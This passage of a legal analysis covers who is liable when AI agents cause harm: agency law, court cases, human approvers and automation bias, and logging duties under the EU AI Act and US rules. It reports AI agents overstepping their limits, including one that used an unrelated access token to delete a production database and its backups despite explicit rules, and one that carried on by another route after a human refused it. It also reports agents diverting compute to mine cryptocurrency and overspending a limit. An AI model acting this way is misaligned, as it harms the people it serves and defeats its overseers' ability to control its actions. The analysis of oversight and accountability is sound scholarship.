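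If a human clerk had carelessly attached the wrong file, the bureau would be liable however well it had chosen and trained the clerk, because emailing payslips was the clerk's job, even when done carelessly. By analogy, an action log recording the AI agent's assigned task and each step it took would show that its email was well within the scope of that task.

IMDA's discussion paper reports a harder case, in which an AI agent began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. A human employee who did this for personal gain would probably be acting outside the scope of employment. But an AI agent has no bank account, so a court may be reluctant to find that it had a private purpose. The log could show that the mining was unrelated to the agent's task, but that alone wouldn't settle whether the deployer should be liable.

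The analogy is also incomplete because vicarious liability normally requires the employee to have committed a tort, and software has no legal duty of care. A court would have to decide what counts as carelessness by an AI agent before it could hold the bureau responsible for it.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose judging an AI agent's conduct by objective standards and holding the people and companies that use it responsible. When the law requires intention, courts could presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. When a professional would owe a client the highest level of care, a firm using an AI agent for the same work would owe it too.

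They mainly argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a person with an AI agent. They also explain why courts sometimes consider a defendant's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats understood their threatening nature, because a stricter rule might deter people from lawful speech. That reason does not apply to a program, which has no such freedom to protect.

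If courts took this approach, the AI agent's reasoning trace would matter less and the record of its actions would matter more. But Ayres and Balkin mention both negligence and strict liability without choosing between them. That choice could decide the payroll bureau's case, because a careful bureau would pay under a true equivalent of *respondeat superior* but might not under a rule about reasonable design and use.

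In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) likewise treat an AI agent's conduct as legally significant without making the agent a legal person. They suggest factors for deciding when a court should treat that conduct as intentional. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they separate an entity's legal status from attribution, or how the law assigns intent and responsibility.

### Loyalty, wages and fear of sanction

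Critics can fairly object that agency law was built around people. A legal agent owes the principal loyalty, wants to be paid and can be sued, dismissed or shamed. Kolt argues that these controls may fail with AI agents. Pay doesn't motivate software, and fines and prison don't deter it. Giving an AI agent its own money to care about would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures by AI agents also come from incompetence, which better incentives wouldn't fix.

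Loyalty is also a difficulty, because an AI agent built by a profit-making company might use its user's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties with whom AI agents deal. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) proposed a bill that would require AI agents with access to a consumer's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner".

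These objections are strongest against using agency law to protect the principal. Dunmore and the bureau's victims don't depend on the AI agent's loyalty to the bureau. Vicarious liability doesn't require pay either, since section 7.07 covers unpaid work. If anything, the fact that nobody can deter the software is a reason to put the cost on someone who can be deterred.

A principal's liability for a legal agent's torts depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt warns that if this old rule is applied too literally, a firm might escape liability by giving up control of its AI agent. He recommends better records, among other measures. A human agent already has a duty to keep and render accounts to the principal, and software can produce far more detailed ones automatically. But Kolt also points out that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them.

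### When the AI agent breaks its instructions

In late April 2026, Cursor, a coding system running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the AI agent had hit a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume, along with the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent listed them afterwards in a written confession.

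Suppose a car rental firm lost bookings and sued PocketOS. If a human contractor had deleted the data, PocketOS could argue that the contractor had no authority to do so, and the rental firm might sue the contractor instead. With an AI agent, there is no one else to blame or sue. Under the Restatement's comment, proof that the program broke its rules shows that PocketOS's instrument malfunctioned, but the deletion is still PocketOS's act. The rental firm would still need a legal basis for its claim, such as a broken contract.

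In a negligence claim, the record would both help and hurt PocketOS, much like the log of the AI agent that released a bug fix without approval. Brinsa observes that the AI agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. The same is true of the laptop order, where Patel wrote a limit of $2,000 but the payment account let the AI agent spend $7,000.

### What courts have decided

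The leading decision on contracts between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, from Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. In April 2017, a fault cut the exchange off from outside market prices. The platform began forcing the sale of two customers' positions, and almost the only offers left were B2C2's, at fallback prices of about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for some 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

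Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. No one at B2C2 had considered the trades before they happened, so the majority looked at what the company's programmer knew between writing the program and the trades. He had set the fallback price to deal with a market that had run short of offers, and he did not know that anyone would buy under a mistaken belief. The court also held that the customers were wrong about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won on the contract claim by four judges to one.

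Lord Mance, dissenting, thought it made little sense to look for knowledge in a programmer who could not have foreseen the trades. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have set them aside because the error was obvious.

The majority's test makes a dated record of the programmer's choices valuable, but the test is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody writes the model's decisions in advance. The court stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output. If the bureau's AI agent had ordered 4,000 laptops, Lord Mance's approach would give a clearer answer, since any reasonable dealer would have queried the order.

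In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow this. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat, so he didn't depend on the airline's records. A private instruction telling the chatbot not to discuss refunds would hardly have helped Air Canada, because Moffatt couldn't have known about it.

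A German court took a similar approach in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". It didn't need agency law because it regarded the words as Google's own.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a different relationship, between a software supplier and its customers. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated against him when he applied to employers that used it. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday itself, rather than its software, was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to the company. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers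 the case significant because it suggests that a supplier can be directly liable for work its customers delegate to it. The court hasn't yet decided whether anyone discriminated. Logs showing whether Workday's software or an employer's own criteria led to a rejection could be important evidence.

A user's authority also has limits. In March 2026, another federal court in California ordered Perplexity to stop its Comet shopping agent from entering Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. The customers had permitted this access, but Amazon had not. The case went to the Ninth Circuit. If the order stands, even a perfect record of the user's consent will not be enough to prove that an AI agent was authorised to access someone else's computers.

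### Electronic-agent statutes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, covers automated contracts. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review. Despite the name, the drafters treated it as a tool in their comments, and made the person who uses it responsible for the results. They also foresaw that AI might one day act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

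Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions, in the wording of Connecticut's version, which Ayres and Balkin quote. The bureau therefore can't escape the Dunmore order by arguing that nobody there read it. The Act does not specify what happens when a program exceeds its instructions, so other law determines that.

A log can also matter under Section 9, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. A party can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. If the log showed that an intruder had stolen Patel's password and placed the order, the bureau could argue that the order was never its act, which would be a much better defence than a broken spending limit.

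Under Section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent may be able to cancel the transaction if the program offered no chance to correct the error. The person must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the transaction. This protects a human customer who types 14 instead of 4 into Dunmore's website, but it gives the bureau no similar right when its own AI agent makes the error.

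### The FTC chair on audit trails

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, takes much the same view as the drafters of the 1999 Act. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that when companies had described systems escaping human control, audit trails later showed that the systems were following instructions.

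Ferguson said at a conference that "audit trails tell the real story", but he was not announcing a rule, as Hennis (2026) notes in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*. Zweifel-Keegan therefore goes too far in *A view from DC* by concluding from the remark that companies now face a de facto federal standard requiring unchangeable logs of who authorised a task, which permissions it had and which limits applied. The PocketOS deletion also shows that an audit trail won't always establish that an agent followed its instructions. Still, the FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, so firms have reason to expect requests for such records.

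### Whom a record of limited authority protects

The $2,000 limit protects the bureau against Dunmore only if Dunmore knew of it or should have realised that something was wrong. A limit recorded only in the bureau's own log gives Dunmore neither that knowledge nor a reason for suspicion. Tamper-evidence doesn't change this, since a checkpoint can prove that Patel set the limit at 09:00 but not that anyone told Dunmore.

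The employee in the payroll case never relied on the AI agent's authority. If a court treats the email as the bureau's own act, or applies the employment analogy, an instruction to send only Harlow Dental's payslips is not a defense. The instruction helps the bureau only where the issue is whether the bureau itself took care.

The record is more useful in a dispute between the bureau and the system provider, because their contract can include the spending limit as a term. Frankfurt Kurnit expects deployers to ask suppliers to cover losses from unauthorised conduct by AI agents, and suppliers to ask for disclaimers and human oversight in return. If the provider promised that its AI agent would obey spending limits, the entries at 09:00 and 09:11 come close to proving that the provider broke its promise. If the provider instead told customers in the contract to cap the payment account, it can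 use the same order to show that the bureau never did.

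## Is the person who approved the action responsible?

Chen clicked "approve" four seconds after the payroll request appeared, and the wrong file went out. The bureau and the system provider may both want to blame Chen's approval. How much that approval helps their case depends partly on who the approver is. Chen is an employee of the deployer, but an approver could also be an outside professional or a private user who clicks "allow" on their own AI agent's request.

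### Employees, professionals and private users

Under English and US law, employees are personally liable for their own carelessness, so the victim of the leak could sue Chen. That would rarely be worth the trouble, because the bureau is also liable for careless work by its staff, has more money and probably has insurance.

The bureau could then try to recover the money from Chen, though Chen is more likely to lose the job than to pay damages. The House of Lords allowed such a claim in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), where a lorry driver had injured his own father at work. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring these claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. California's Labor Code generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs.

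The bureau therefore still bears the loss even if a log shows that Chen was careless. The log may even make the victim's claim easier because Chen, unlike the AI agent, can be negligent in the ordinary legal sense, so the victim needs no analogy to hold the bureau liable as an employer.

Suppose the bureau instead pays an outside accountant to check each payroll run. With some exceptions, firms aren't liable for the carelessness of independent contractors. If the bureau took reasonable care itself, the victim might have a claim only against the accountant, so the approval log could change who pays. A court would judge the accountant by the standard of a competent member of the profession.

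Professional duties can also expose an employee to personal liability. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the English Court of Appeal held an employed surveyor personally liable to a house buyer for a valuation he had signed. His employer had gone bankrupt. US lawyers personally vouch for the court filings they sign. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had signed it without checking the other's research.

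A private user has no employer to pay instead. In the test case from IMDA's paper, users remain responsible under the company's terms for whatever the AI agent does. That term may weaken Alice's claim against the company, subject to laws such as Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act. It doesn't give the strangers whose data leaked a claim against her, so they would still have to prove she was negligent. Members of the group noted that the law could vary the standard with the user's profile, as it does for executive and non-executive directors. An engineer who allows a destructive command might be negligent where Alice would not be. Some members also worried that sparing users all liability would give them less reason to use AI agents responsibly.

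### How often approvers catch a bad request

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, a coding AI agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In an experiment reported in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through a coding session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

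Anthropic was arguing for an automated check to replace manual approval, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Developers with something to lose may do better, but they would have to do far better for their approval to be a dependable safeguard.

People outside the software industry also approve many of the actions an AI agent proposes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who decided on every action separately approved 40.3% of the out-of-task actions. Another group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose to be asked, then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about.

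In that second group, a human had approved 133 of the 148 out-of-task actions that went ahead. In a log of the day, those approvals would look like consent, and some of them probably were. When asked about every action, 88% of participants let the AI agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

Approvers can be confident and wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers code from an AI agent that sometimes contained a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because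 they were reading. A log that counts clicks and keystrokes as a sign of attention could therefore make the failed reviews look more attentive than the successful ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, and training doesn't remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. Half could consult GPT-4o advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half could consult error-free advice. The first group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the second scored 84.9%. GPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters little because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

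Experienced reviewers are better at catching an AI's mistakes, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If a court expects a competent professional to catch an AI agent's mistakes, it may be setting a standard that many competent professionals don't meet.

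*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), however, compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. These participants answered before they saw the AI's answer. Approvers usually see the AI agent's proposal first, which may explain part of the difference.

Better review screens have had mixed results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, showing accuracy ratings beside each AI recommendation raised physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that stated the task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and were more confident in their decisions, but accuracy barely changed.

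### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame for the failure of a complex system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over it. The operator is like a car's crumple zone, except that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation instead of a driver. Headlines blamed human error for the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from a different tank, which misled them.

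Elish also describes the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators then reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in Volvo safety features were off while Uber's system was driving. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the company settled with the victim's family.

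One party therefore paid and another was blamed. Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability. The distinction matters for employees like Chen, because the bureau may pay all the damages and still dismiss Chen, citing the approval log.

The argument for holding the approver responsible is that approval is often the last real chance to prevent harm. The developer can't know which file a payroll bureau will send to which client, but the approver can check. If approving carried no responsibility, people would have even less reason to read what they approve. They also seem to refuse requests when those requests deserve thought. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests.

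This is a good argument for holding people responsible for a plan they had time to read, but a much weaker one when they are approving the hundredth prompt of the day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that overseeing an automated system wears down the skills the overseer needs in a rare emergency.

Having the last chance to stop the action doesn't make the approver solely responsible in law either. Courts generally hold an earlier party liable despite someone else's later carelessness if that carelessness was foreseeable. Because approval rates like these have been published, a system provider would struggle to argue that reflexive approval was unforeseeable.

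### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers and firms

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, notice anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For some biometric identification, two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

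Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article imposes duties on the individual overseer, so if a deployer puts an untrained clerk in charge of approvals, the deployer is in breach, not the clerk.

Article 26 doesn't apply to private users because the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. The payroll bureau's AI agent probably isn't high-risk, so neither article would bind the bureau, although a court might still consider them when deciding what reasonable care requires.

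The awareness requirement looks like the weakest part. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the requirement will be hard to enforce. The trial with 44 physicians supports this criticism, since their training had covered how to evaluate AI output critically. An overseer who knows about automation bias can still face 140 requests a day, and neither article limits that number.

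### Careless approver or badly designed step?

The payroll log contains Chen's name and two times, which isn't enough to determine whose fault the approval was. The two invented entries below include more detail. They are from two other payroll firms whose AI agents also attached every client's payslips to an email meant for one client.

| Field | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the approver | Recipient, file name and a list of the 31 clients in the file | "send_email: allow or deny?" |
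| Exact action and arguments | Recorded, with the file's hash | Recorded, with the file's hash |
| Time before approval | 4 minutes 10 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Requests that day | 6th | 140th |
| Power to refuse | One click, or ask a supervisor; no quota | Written reason required; quota of 200 requests a day |
| Refusals in the past month | 9 of 120 | 0 of 2,800 |
| Training | Half a day, with planted errors | None recorded |

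In entry A, the screen showed the mistake, and the approver had time to see it and was free to refuse. This entry shifts blame to the approver. If the approver is an employee, the victim has a straightforward claim against the employer. If the approver is an outside accountant, the accountant may bear the loss. The approver could still argue that they were on the phone while the request was on the screen. Zhao and colleagues point out that no record can show what an approver understood.

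The approval screen didn't show the approver in entry B which file was going where, so it would be hard to call that person careless. The entry is better evidence against the deployer, which set the quota, and against the system provider if its product offered no better screen. Recording the full arguments in the log doesn't help either firm if the approver never saw them.

Some approval prompts show a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 31 involved such prompts. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The approver's background also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that technical users can judge a raw command, but other people typically can't. A prompt that is adequate for an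 engineer might therefore be useless to a payroll clerk.

The approver must be able to refuse in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding a system should not harm a reviewer's career when the reviewer has a throughput target. The quota in entry B makes that protection doubtful. Having to give a written reason also discourages refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A refusal may also fail to stop the action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests from an AI agent, which then carried on by another route. A useful log would therefore include what the agent did after each refusal.

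Most real entries will fall between these two, perhaps showing that the approver took twenty seconds and could see the file name. In such cases, a court can learn more from the approver's history than from the single entry. A firm can also test its approvers by planting bad requests, as Anthropic did, and logging how many they catch. If the bureau had learned in September that its staff caught only one in twenty planted requests, it could hardly present their approval in November as a serious precaution.

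A victim who proves bad design still has to show that a better design would have prevented the leak, which could be hard. Suppose the victim argues that the bureau should have given approvers fewer requests. In Anthropic's figures, testers missed about 95% of dangerous commands late in a session and 83% early on. As a rough estimate, the probability that fewer requests would have prevented a given miss is therefore (95 − 83) / 95, or about 13%, far below the "more likely than not" standard.

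If a suitable automated check was available, the victim's best argument is that the bureau should have added it instead of relying on Chen alone. Anthropic's check blocked 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that testers approved, or 88%. However, a check designed for shell commands may not recognise a wrong attachment, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

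## What does the law require to be logged, and for how long?

The payroll bureau keeps an action log voluntarily. The EU AI Act contains the most detailed general duty to log what AI systems do, but that duty doesn't start until December 2027 and may not cover the bureau's AI agent even then. Other laws mostly require AI companies to report serious incidents, or firms in particular industries to preserve business records. Each of these duties helps the employee whose bank details leaked only if the required record would identify who caused the harm. For that, the record has to show which AI agent acted, on whose instruction, with whose approval and with what arguments.

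### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Under *Article 12* of the Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying dangerous situations or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. These purposes all concern supervising the system rather than compensating people it has harmed.

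The Act doesn't specify what data to record, according to the aai-institute's guidance for engineers. A provider might therefore log that its AI agent called an email tool at 14:07 and leave out the recipient and the attachment. A regulator could object that nobody can spot a dangerous situation from such an entry, but the Act's text doesn't settle whether the entry is sufficient. Zhao and colleagues add that Article 12 doesn't specify who should write the records, so the AI agent's own software can write all of them.

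The exception is remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out faces in a crowd. For these systems, Article 12 lists minimum contents for the log: when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Someone wrongly arrested after a false match could learn from the log which image matched and who confirmed it, but might not learn who ordered the search or who put the wrong photograph in the database.

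Article 19 sets how long the provider must keep the logs, and Article 26 sets how long the deployer must keep them. For an AI agent, the provider is usually the system provider. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules keep the logs with their other regulatory documents.

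The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a victim has three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A firm that kept logs for only six months could delete the relevant entries two and a half years before that deadline, or earlier if the victim took time to discover the harm. A longer period may be "appropriate" for some systems, but the Act doesn't specify which ones.

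The words "under their control" leave another gap. The system provider may hold the record of tool calls, while the company hosting the model holds the prompts and a third firm holds the tool's results. A deployer that sees only a dashboard may control none of these records. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use that agreement to obtain the host's logs, although the Act doesn't specifically require this.

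It's also unclear what happens if a deployer switches logging off. Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs that the system generates, but with logging off there are none to keep. The deployer would more likely be breaking its separate duty to follow the provider's instructions for use, if those instructions said to leave logging on.

None of the three articles requires tamper-evidence. The Act's cybersecurity rules do require high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. That might help protect a log against an intruder, but a firm isn't a third party to its own log. As the articles are worded, a firm could keep six months of entries in an ordinary database that its staff can edit.

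### When the duties start

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The stated reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe the duty to record events as already in force, which is more than a year too early.

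Many systems already on the market will be exempt for longer. The Act applies to a high-risk system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and a system's sale date is the date the first unit of its type and model went on sale. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore be sold for years without Article 12 logs. But the exemption may not last long for AI agents, because providers often replace the underlying AI model, and a regulator could well treat that as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

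The rules for some physical products are still unwritten. The regulation moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and required the European Commission to add matching requirements, including one on keeping logs, to machinery law. These must apply by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission may limit duties such as those in Articles 12 and 19 where existing product law gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to decide which ones.

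The regulation also gave the Commission's AI Office the power to order a company to retain all the data and documents the office considers necessary to check compliance, which could preserve evidence for much longer than six months. This power mainly covers AI systems from companies that also develop the underlying general-purpose model, such as a model developer's own AI agent. It exists to help the office enforce the Act, and a victim can't invoke it.

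### Which AI agents count as high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside safety certification, or if its intended purpose is a use listed in Annex III. In employment, the list covers recruitment and decisions about matters such as promotion, dismissal and performance. The list doesn't include emailing payslips, writing software or booking fitness classes. The coding system that deleted PocketOS's database would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk class, as would an assistant like Alice's if its provider sold it only for personal errands. Even a system used for a listed purpose can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task and doesn't profile people.

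General-purpose AI agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification takes into account how the provider presents the product in its instructions, contracts and advertising. If these describe a system as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. Banning such uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising encouraged them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole under the draft, which should make it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment agent into several harmless-looking parts.

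This could bring the payroll agent into the high-risk class after all. If its provider sells it as an assistant for "any office task", including screening job applicants, the bureau would arguably be using a high-risk system and would have to keep the agent's logs, even though it uses the agent only to send payslips. The provider could avoid this by ruling out recruitment clearly and consistently in all its materials. If the bureau then used the agent to rank applicants anyway, it could take on the provider's duties, because it would have changed the system's intended purpose.

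The guidelines are not binding. DLA Piper notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, and that the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026.

### Technical standards

Article 12 leaves the details to technical standards. A firm that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally endorsed for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. European standards bodies are preparing prEN 18229-1, which deals with logging. Zhao and colleagues list it as "under approval" in late September 2026. The international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final-draft stage in August, but it doesn't create the presumption unless the EU endorses it.

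The IETF's draft *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS), which separates a confirmation from a grant, says that audit records must be tamper-evident. They should also let someone reconstruct what an AI agent did and what authority it had. But the draft's seven minimum fields include only the action requested, not the arguments that determine its effect. A record of the payroll email could meet that minimum by showing that the AI agent asked to send an email, without mentioning Harlow Dental or the attached file. Even if a hash chain protected that record, it couldn't show what went wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding the arguments to the minimum fields and naming a second system, such as a mail gateway, to keep its own record of each important type of action. AIMS is unfinished, and even a final version would create no legal duty by itself.

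Du and Chen have a more demanding design for groups of AI agents and robots, though no current law requires anything like it. They observe that existing logs are meant for debugging, so an investigator can't rely on them to prove who wrote an entry or where it falls in the sequence, or to show whether entries are missing. In their system, the author of every message signs it and cites the earlier messages that prompted it. If one AI agent at the bureau chose the file and another sent it, the second agent's message would have to cite the first agent's. An investigator could follow the citations back to Ortiz's instruction, as long as the agents didn't influence each other through an unrecorded channel.

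### Singapore's guidance

IMDA's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige anyone to keep a log for a given period. Its most relevant recommendation is to extend identity management to AI agents, so that an organisation can track what each one does and establish who is accountable for it. If the bureau ran ten AI agents through one shared email account, a log could list every message and still not show which agent had sent the payslips.

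The 2026 Singapore Consensus is also non-binding, but it sets out each party's role in more detail. It recommends that the firm that builds an AI agent record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and reasoning traces, and give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs and make them tamper-evident. When several agents work together, the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates them, should keep the records consistent across agents and organisations.

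This would produce a much better record of the payroll email than the minimum under Article 12 or AIMS, since it would include the recipient and the file. But this division of work makes the deployer responsible for tamper-evidence, even though the deployer is often the party most likely to be sued. Unless someone outside the bureau also holds checkpoints, the employee would have to trust the bureau not to tamper with the log.

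The Consensus also describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an AI system's decisions. That may be true of official guidance, but it overstates what EU law requires. Of these three features, Article 12 explicitly requires only automatic logging.

### US state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the largest developers of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three almost certainly don't apply to the payroll bureau or its system provider. Judging by their texts, none requires action logs.

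| Law | In force | Main duty relevant to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

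A company writes an incident report after the event, when it may already expect to be sued. In California, the report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these reports, so a victim couldn't use it to get a copy. The threshold for reporting is also well above an error like a misdirected email. One type of critical incident, for example, is a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.

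Audits might do more to encourage good records, since an auditor who can't check a developer's statements about its safety practices may ask for logs. But an annual audit of a developer would rarely look at one customer's AI agent. These laws are meant to warn governments about catastrophic risks, so it's understandable that they don't help identify who approved a particular action.

### The broker-dealer rule

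In finance, some firms must keep changes to their records traceable. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. In October 2022, the SEC added an alternative. A firm may now use a system that allows changes if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every modification and deletion, including who made it where that applies, and can recreate the original record.

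Under such a rule, someone at the payroll bureau could still change the attachment's name to payslips_october_harlow.pdf, but the old name, the time of the change and the editor's identity would have to stay on record. The rule doesn't require hash chains or outside checkpoints, so someone who controlled both the record and its audit trail might still be able to falsify both. It relies partly on supervision instead, requiring either a senior officer or an outside company to formally undertake to give regulators access to the records.

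A companion rule, 17a-3, specifies what the records must contain. For a customer's order, the firm must record the terms, the account, the times it received and entered the order, the employee responsible for the account, and any other person who entered or accepted the order. It must generally keep these records for three years, and core accounts such as ledgers for six.

Of these duties, this one comes closest to identifying who caused a harmful action, because it requires a record of the people as well as the action. But it doesn't fit AI agents well. If an AI agent at a brokerage enters the wrong order, there may be no "other person" to record, and the entry might name only the employee in charge of the account. The customer would still learn who was supposed to be supervising the agent, but not whether the mistake came from the instruction, the model or the trading tool.

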